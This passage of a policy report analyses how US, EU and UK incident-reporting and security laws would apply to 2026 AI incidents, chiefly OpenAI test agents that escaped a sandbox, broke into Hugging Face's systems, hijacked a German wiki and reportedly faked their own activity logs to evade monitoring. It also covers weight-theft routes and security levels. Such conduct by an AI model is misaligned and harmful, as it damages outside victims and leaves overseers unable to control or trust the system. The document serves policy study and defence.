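- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

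So a theft of model weights is reportable in its own right only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a spy copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to report it to either state, even if it found out the same day.

The second item could still cover a narrow set of weight thefts, because the laws count intangible property. If a model stole weights worth more than $1 billion without human oversight, the theft itself might qualify, but a theft by human hackers would not, because the definition requires the model to do the stealing.

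Lawmakers considered a wider rule. Amendments added the requirement of death or injury to SB 53, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's original act listed unauthorised access to weights as a possible safety incident in itself, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

The current injury condition makes the rule useless as an early warning, because any injury would probably come months after the theft, from a copy the developer could no longer trace. The EU code is more useful because it treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline. Anthropic would almost certainly have to tell investors about a theft too, since its weights are central to its value.

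### The pending American and British rules

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize it and moved its target to May 2026.

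As introduced in November 2025, the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cyber rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to warn their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of a significant incident and report fully within 72 hours. Many details depend on further regulations. The bill does not single out AI developers, although regulators could designate one as a critical supplier.

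### Applying the rules to OpenAI's breach in May

OpenAI has published enough about the TanStack attack to show how these rules would apply to it. The relevant facts are the two infected devices, the stolen credentials and the signing certificates kept in the same repositories. The table assumes that all the rules were in force and that OpenAI was a listed company, which it was not.

| Rule | Report due? | Main reason |
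|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | The attack injured nobody and did not involve a model |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not | No model caused the breach, and OpenAI found no theft of weights |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably | Attackers with a certificate could pass malware off as an OpenAI app |
| NIS2 | Probably not | OpenAI reported no disruption, and it may not be in a covered sector |
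| Securities rules | Probably not | The known losses were too small to matter to most investors |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Yes, if OpenAI counts as critical infrastructure | The attackers got in through a supply-chain compromise |
| UK bill, as introduced | Probably not | OpenAI reported no effect on services |

Whether OpenAI would have to report is least clear under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers incidents that are "capable of" putting malicious code on users' devices, so it could apply even if OpenAI did not know that anyone had misused a certificate. OpenAI could argue that Apple's checks would have blocked a fake Mac app by default, but users can override those checks, and the repositories also held certificates for other systems.

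If OpenAI discovered the malware on 12 May, the day after the malware was released, it would have owed a warning by 13 May, a fuller notice by 15 May and a final report by 15 June. OpenAI told the public on 13 May, so a legal duty would not have informed the public much sooner. The main benefit would have been the final report to the authorities, which could have settled whether the attackers took the certificates.

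CIRCIA's proposed rule would cover the same breach for a different reason. It counts any unauthorised access through a supply-chain compromise as reportable, even if little damage follows. A rule this broad would give CISA a much better picture of attacks like the one on TanStack, but also many reports of minor infections.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the company's reconstruction, which dates the recovered activity from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face therefore probably contained the breach around 13 July.

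Hugging Face disclosed the breach to the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had already reported the breach to law enforcement, but did not know whose models were responsible. Commercial models' safeguards had blocked its attempts to analyse the attack records, so it used an open-weight model.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI identified the suspicious activity inside its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, learned they were already cancelled, and realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. This sequence comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

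OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice and about eight days after containment. It published a technical report on 26 August, after Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure for a fuller account.

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services. Snow told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered it.

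As written, SB 53's evaluation exclusion applies only to deception by a model, and only in a test designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

This distinction may matter because METR reported, after Snow spoke, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents did so to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI may have had a duty to report after all.

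It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to the Hugging Face breach. An internal research model carried out most of the breach, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the duty may not cover a model its developer never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

OpenAI did file an EU report about a separate incident that spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The European Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell what "without undue delay" means in practice.

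Much of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure, which lets the developer limit what outsiders can examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to records from 26 June to 13 July only. Both organisations agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The number of similar incidents that other developers have not disclosed is unknown.

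California may close some of these gaps. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53 and that the governor ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

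### When the developer's clock should start

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff decided the test could continue. In its August report, OpenAI accepted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

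The table applies three deadlines to three possible starting points, as if the incident had been reportable.

| Clock starts | 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 5 days (EU code) | 15 days (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, OpenAI's second alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 16 July, Hugging Face's notice | 19 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| 20 July, OpenAI makes the connection | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

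If the clock started on 20 July, OpenAI's public statement the next day would have met all three deadlines. But starting the clock only when the developer makes the connection favours developers that investigate less thoroughly. SB 53 risks this because its deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident. The RAISE Act is better because its clock can also start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if it hasn't yet concluded that one did.

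If the clock had started on 27 June, a report would have been due under New York's deadline nine days before the first recovered activity at Hugging Face. But at that point OpenAI had only an alert about its own network and no outside victim. If every such alert required a full report, the authorities would receive so many that they might miss the important ones.

Starting the deadline from the victim's notice has a different weakness. Hugging Face could not name the model, so every developer would have faced a deadline for an incident that only one of them had caused.

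A fairer rule would require developers to search their records promptly when a victim publishes traces of an attack by AI agents. The reporting deadline would then run from when the search gave them reason to believe their model was involved. Developers could also be required to send the government a separate, shorter report of any escape from a test environment, even if no outsider was harmed. In this case, that second duty would have mattered more, since the longest delay came before the breach.

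An organisation also needs to know quickly if a developer's model has broken into its systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but do not separately require them to tell the victim. OpenAI says it is notifying the owners of other services whose accounts its models used, but it is doing so by choice.

### Flaws that AI finds in other people's software

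Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately, then publishing it after a fix is released or an agreed time has passed. Publishing the details lets others check the fix and look for similar mistakes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet that deadline, it publishes the details 30 days after the fix.

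OpenAI followed this general approach with flaws its models found in Artifactory, JFrog's software for storing packages. Its 21 July statement did not name the product. OpenAI named it a week later, and JFrog's release notes for a new version credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. A company with paid staff and only a few urgent reports to handle can work this quickly.

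The process fails when volunteers receive thousands of reports. In November 2026, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unfixed. If a 90-day deadline began for all of them at once, and maintainers continued to fix about 100 a month, roughly 4,150 flaws, or 93%, would become public without a fix.

A finder can avoid some of this by reporting the most dangerous flaws first, attaching a tested fix and agreeing with each project on how many reports it can handle. But these steps leave other flaws unreported for longer, and someone else may find them in the meantime.

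### Whether to publish sooner

The argument for publishing flaws sooner is that keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it, and AI makes attackers more likely to find it independently. A public deadline also puts pressure on makers that would otherwise ignore a report, and users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature or take the system offline.

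However, publishing a flaw tells every attacker about it at once, and pressure does little to help a volunteer who already has a backlog. Even confidential reports carry some risk. Before the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, security experts warned that a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for spies.

A simple model can show when each side is right. If a finder keeps a flaw secret for $D$ months and the maker fixes it $F$ months after publication, the expected time for which attackers know about an unfixed flaw is

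$$E = D - \frac{1-e^{-rD}}{r} + F$$

where $r$ is the monthly rate at which attackers would find the flaw themselves. The table uses invented figures, and assumes that without publication the maker would take 12 months.

| Attackers' rate of discovery | Secret until the fix at month 12 | Published at month 3, fixed at month 4 | Published at month 3, fixed at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 0.7 months | 1.0 months | 9.0 months |
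| 10% a month | 5.0 months | 1.4 months | 9.4 months |

If early publication speeds up the fix, it is much better than secrecy when attackers often find the same flaws, and slightly worse when they rarely do. If it doesn't speed up the fix, it is worse in both cases. This favours short disclosure deadlines for well-staffed companies and more flexible ones for volunteers.

Finders can also announce that a flaw exists without publishing technical details. Since 2025, Project Zero has done this within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the affected product. Users then know that a fix is coming, but attackers also learn where to look.

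Early notice of an incident is easier to justify, because users can often act on it immediately. Hugging Face, for example, advised users to replace their access tokens before it had finished investigating.

But first accounts are often incomplete. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies' initial descriptions differed materially. Companies may also fear that an early statement will be used against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not prevent a victim from suing. A short notice with practical advice, followed by a fuller account, avoids much of the risk of error without making users wait.

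## Security obligations of frontier AI developers

California requires large frontier AI developers to publish how they protect their model weights, but sets no standard for that protection. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and can fine developers that don't provide it. Both sets of rules focus on the model itself, although most of the known attacks on developers in 2026 came through software packages, keys and suppliers.

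### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources and sets a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. Developers and policymakers often use the report's terms to describe the protection of weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building.

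| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | A second login step, a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
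| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world, eight layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Security layers help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If attackers get through any one layer 10% of the time, they would get through two layers 1% of the time, four layers 0.01% of the time, and eight layers once in 100 million attempts. But this assumes the layers fail independently. If all eight use software from one supplier, and there is a 1% chance that attackers have compromised it in a way that opens every layer, the overall risk stays at about 1% however many such layers the developer adds.

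Limiting how fast data can leave a system makes a large model harder to steal. If the hardware let out one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 11.6 days, which gives the developer time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they would barely affect normal work, and others thought they would severely disrupt it without stopping thieves.

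The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on what security levels SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime, so a developer's claim to have reached SL4 is its own assessment.

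A non-profit task force is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and AI chips that protect a model even if the computer around them is compromised. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though that does not mean they endorse the draft or that their companies will follow it.

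### What developers have committed to

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if competitors match them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 unilaterally. Its plans include researching unusual security measures, keeping complete logs of critical AI development,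 and using AI to search those logs for threats.

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Its recommendation of roughly SL4 therefore now applies to its own work. The policy's one firmer promise is that Anthropic would delay its own work as needed to meet the industry-wide recommendations if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to a model this capable.

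OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, screens staff and contractors, and restricts what models can send out while they run. The framework does not name a RAND security level.

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said its Astra system might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting the policy. OpenAI also said that it now monitors Astra for risky actions whenever Astra works as an agent, including in training, and that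 it would recommend security controls to the outside companies that test Astra.

Google DeepMind linked its policy to RAND's security levels more directly. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly SL2 for models that give attackers substantial help with hacking, and roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

Outside checks on these promises are limited. OpenAI is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and gets SOC 2 audits, in which accountants test whether a company's controls worked over a period. Neither was designed to establish whether a foreign intelligence agency could steal a model. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, so a reviewer could complete it without testing the security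 of the weights.

When an Anthropic risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, the company's rules require at least one outside reviewer to receive a nearly complete copy and publish an assessment. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. It can criticise the company's reasoning about security, but reviewing a report does not test whether an attacker could break in.

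### Security duties in law

The EU sets duties and lets developers choose how to meet them, while California and New York mainly require developers to publish their practices and follow them.

| Law | Security duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Protect the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
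| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design products securely, check components and fix flaws | National market regulators | 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | December 2027 |

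For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine would be 0.002% of revenue. The state laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the threat of repeated violations than through a single fine.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without defining "adequate". The EU's code of practice gives more detail. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to stop, including at least their own insiders and outsiders who do not work for a government. They then choose measures to match, such as encrypting weights, limiting who can use unreleased models and having their defences tested. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not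 sign must satisfy Article 55 another way.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer prevents insiders and outsiders from changing or transferring unreleased model weights without permission. The developer decides how strong those protections are, but it must follow what it publishes, and the state can enforce that commitment.

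This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company breaks its framework if it commits to SL4 and misses it, but it can nearly always argue that it met a commitment to "appropriate" measures. OpenAI describes many of its measures in similarly general terms.

Audits could make it harder for developers to keep their promises vague. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits' effect will depend on the standard auditors use and on whether they test systems themselves or mostly read documents.

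The Cyber Resilience Act protects a product's users more than its maker's secrets. From 11 December 2027, makers of software sold in the EU will have to:

- release products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings
- take care that outside components, including open-source ones, do not make the product insecure
- keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies
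- fix flaws promptly, normally for at least five years

These duties will cover a chatbot's desktop or phone app, and remote systems that the maker designed and the app needs in order to work. They generally will not cover a service that people use only through a website. Volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business are exempt.

### Federal action in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which also covers government networks, calls for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Cybersecurity Dive describes the review as a framework for requesting early access, which is weaker than a legal duty to provide it.

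The order also directs CISA to guide other agencies on using AI to secure their networks. CISA's acting director said the agency would soon publish binding directives, including requirements for managing vulnerabilities, and give its government partners access to AI tools. Such directives apply to civilian federal agencies, not to AI developers.

Early access could give the government time to prepare for a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. But testing a model's capabilities does not show how securely its developer stores it. CSIS, which supports the review, also wants a new research centre that would have access to details such as model weights and analyse models after release. Attackers would then have another place to steal the weights from, so the centre would need protection at least as strong as the developers'.

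In October 2026, after several companies' models had broken out of tests, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The Commerce Department's AI centre, part of NIST, helped write the document, which uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for highly capable AI.

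The agencies recommend several layers of technical safeguards. Developers should give agents only the access they need for a task, restrict and monitor their connections, and be able to stop them quickly. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in a test's security. People should help test these safeguards before use, and outside auditors should examine them. The advice also applies to organisations that evaluate models, which matters because Anthropic traced several of its incidents to tests that a partner had built.

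Senior executives should also be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff let a test continue despite an alert. An executive might have made the same decision, but would have been clearly responsible for it.

Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to audit them, and should use established security firms. Those firms have more experience with break-ins, but an auditor also needs to understand how models behave under testing. A developer may therefore need both kinds of auditor.

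Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies' advice leaves victims exposed. The agencies tell developers to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents and to coordinate with anyone affected, but a developer faces no penalty for ignoring this advice, and a victim cannot demand that it comply.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can put pressure on developers more directly. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC does not need a new AI law to do this, because its authority comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that Congress passed in 1938.

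The FTC has long used this ban against companies whose security was poor or fell short of what they had told customers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it often obtains a settlement that requires regular outside security assessments for 20 years, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the settlement. An inquiry is not a finding that either developer did anything wrong.

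### Attacks that came through packages, keys and suppliers

A developer could meet all its commitments to secure its model weights and still suffer most of the attacks on AI companies described in 2026. The infected packages at OpenAI and Mistral put certificates and passwords at risk but, as far as either company could tell, not weights. The outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview did not need a copy of its weights to do so.

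Mario Vuksan argues in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's incidents involving AI agents came through the software supply chain. His first example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, so he includes cases where the model itself carried out the attack. Laws that define the problem as theft of model weights don't cover these cases either.

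Weights warrant different treatment because a developer cannot recall a stolen model. A poisoned package can also be an attacker's first step towards the weights, and RAND lists supply-chain attacks among the ways to steal them. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers to be as secure as the developer. At SL4, it calls for strict lists of approved programs and demanding standards for how software is built and how its origin is recorded. A developer that followed these requirements would also block many ordinary package attacks, though checking records of origin would not have caught TanStack's malicious packages, whose records were valid.

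In its original levels, RAND deliberately left out attacks that damage or change a model without copying it, such as poisoning its training data. Thiergart and colleagues include these attacks in their draft, which would have developers hold outside data in a separate area until software and people had checked it. They acknowledge, however, that current checks cannot reliably stop a skilled attacker.

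Developers also need to protect their research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to the techniques that make models better. It points out that securing the weights does not protect such a technique, because someone can reveal it in a brief conversation. Developers who focus on weights overlook leaks like the one at Anthropic, where Cathedral's agents reached staff messages.

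The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering the attacks on packages, because it makes companies responsible for the components they choose. It does not prescribe how they must meet this responsibility, so regulators will have to decide whether a company that installs releases within minutes of publication has taken enough care. Waiting a day before installing a release is a reasonable minimum, because it would have kept out the malicious versions of Axios and TanStack.

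Customers' API keys remain a weak point. None of the laws in the table deals specifically with them, and frontier AI laws mostly do not cover the customers and suppliers who lose them. Developers could still reduce the damage from lost keys by making keys expire, capping the spending on each one and warning owners about unusual use.

### Binding rules, voluntary standards and liability

Anthropic's explanation for weakening its own commitments is a good argument for binding rules. If one careful developer stopped to improve its security while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. A rule that applied to every developer would keep the careful one from falling behind. It would also protect people who have no contract with a developer but could be harmed by a stolen model.

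Critics can reply that rules that require specific measures soon become outdated, and that companies may then spend money on compliance that would have bought better security elsewhere. RAND's experts could not agree on what SL4 requires, so a legislature is unlikely to specify this correctly. California and the EU also have little power over a developer that operates and sells its models elsewhere. The objection about outdated measures is weaker against a law that names the attackers a developer must withstand and requires outside testing, but leaves the methods open. The EU's code partly follows this approach, but lets developers choose most of the attackers they must withstand.

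Supporters of voluntary standards argue that they can be produced faster than regulations. The October guidance appeared about three months after the Hugging Face breach, whereas CISA missed its deadline for the CIRCIA reporting rules. Companies may also share more about their weaknesses with a group such as the SL5 task force than with a regulator that can fine them.

A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome, which is when the commitment matters most. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before its models reached the threshold where it recommends SL4. OpenAI is rewriting its policy as its models approach the highest level, and nothing obliges it to make the new version stricter. Voluntary standards are therefore most useful for working out which measures are practical, so that later laws can require them.

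Liability would make developers pay for harm caused by their poor security, whether through stolen weights, compromised packages or leaked keys. No one would have to specify security measures in advance, because companies would look for the cheapest ways to prevent losses. The EU is moving in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but it does not cover businesses' losses.

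Many victims cannot prove who caused their loss. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $3 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm to others. If victims could prove only 20% of that harm in court, the safeguard would save the developer $2 million in damages, so a developer that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

Liability suits losses that victims can trace to their source, such as those from a malicious update that a company shipped to its own customers. It suits stolen model weights much less well, because the thief might use them years later without anyone knowing where they came from, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. For weights, rules that require protection before a theft make the most sense, because no payment afterwards would get the model back.
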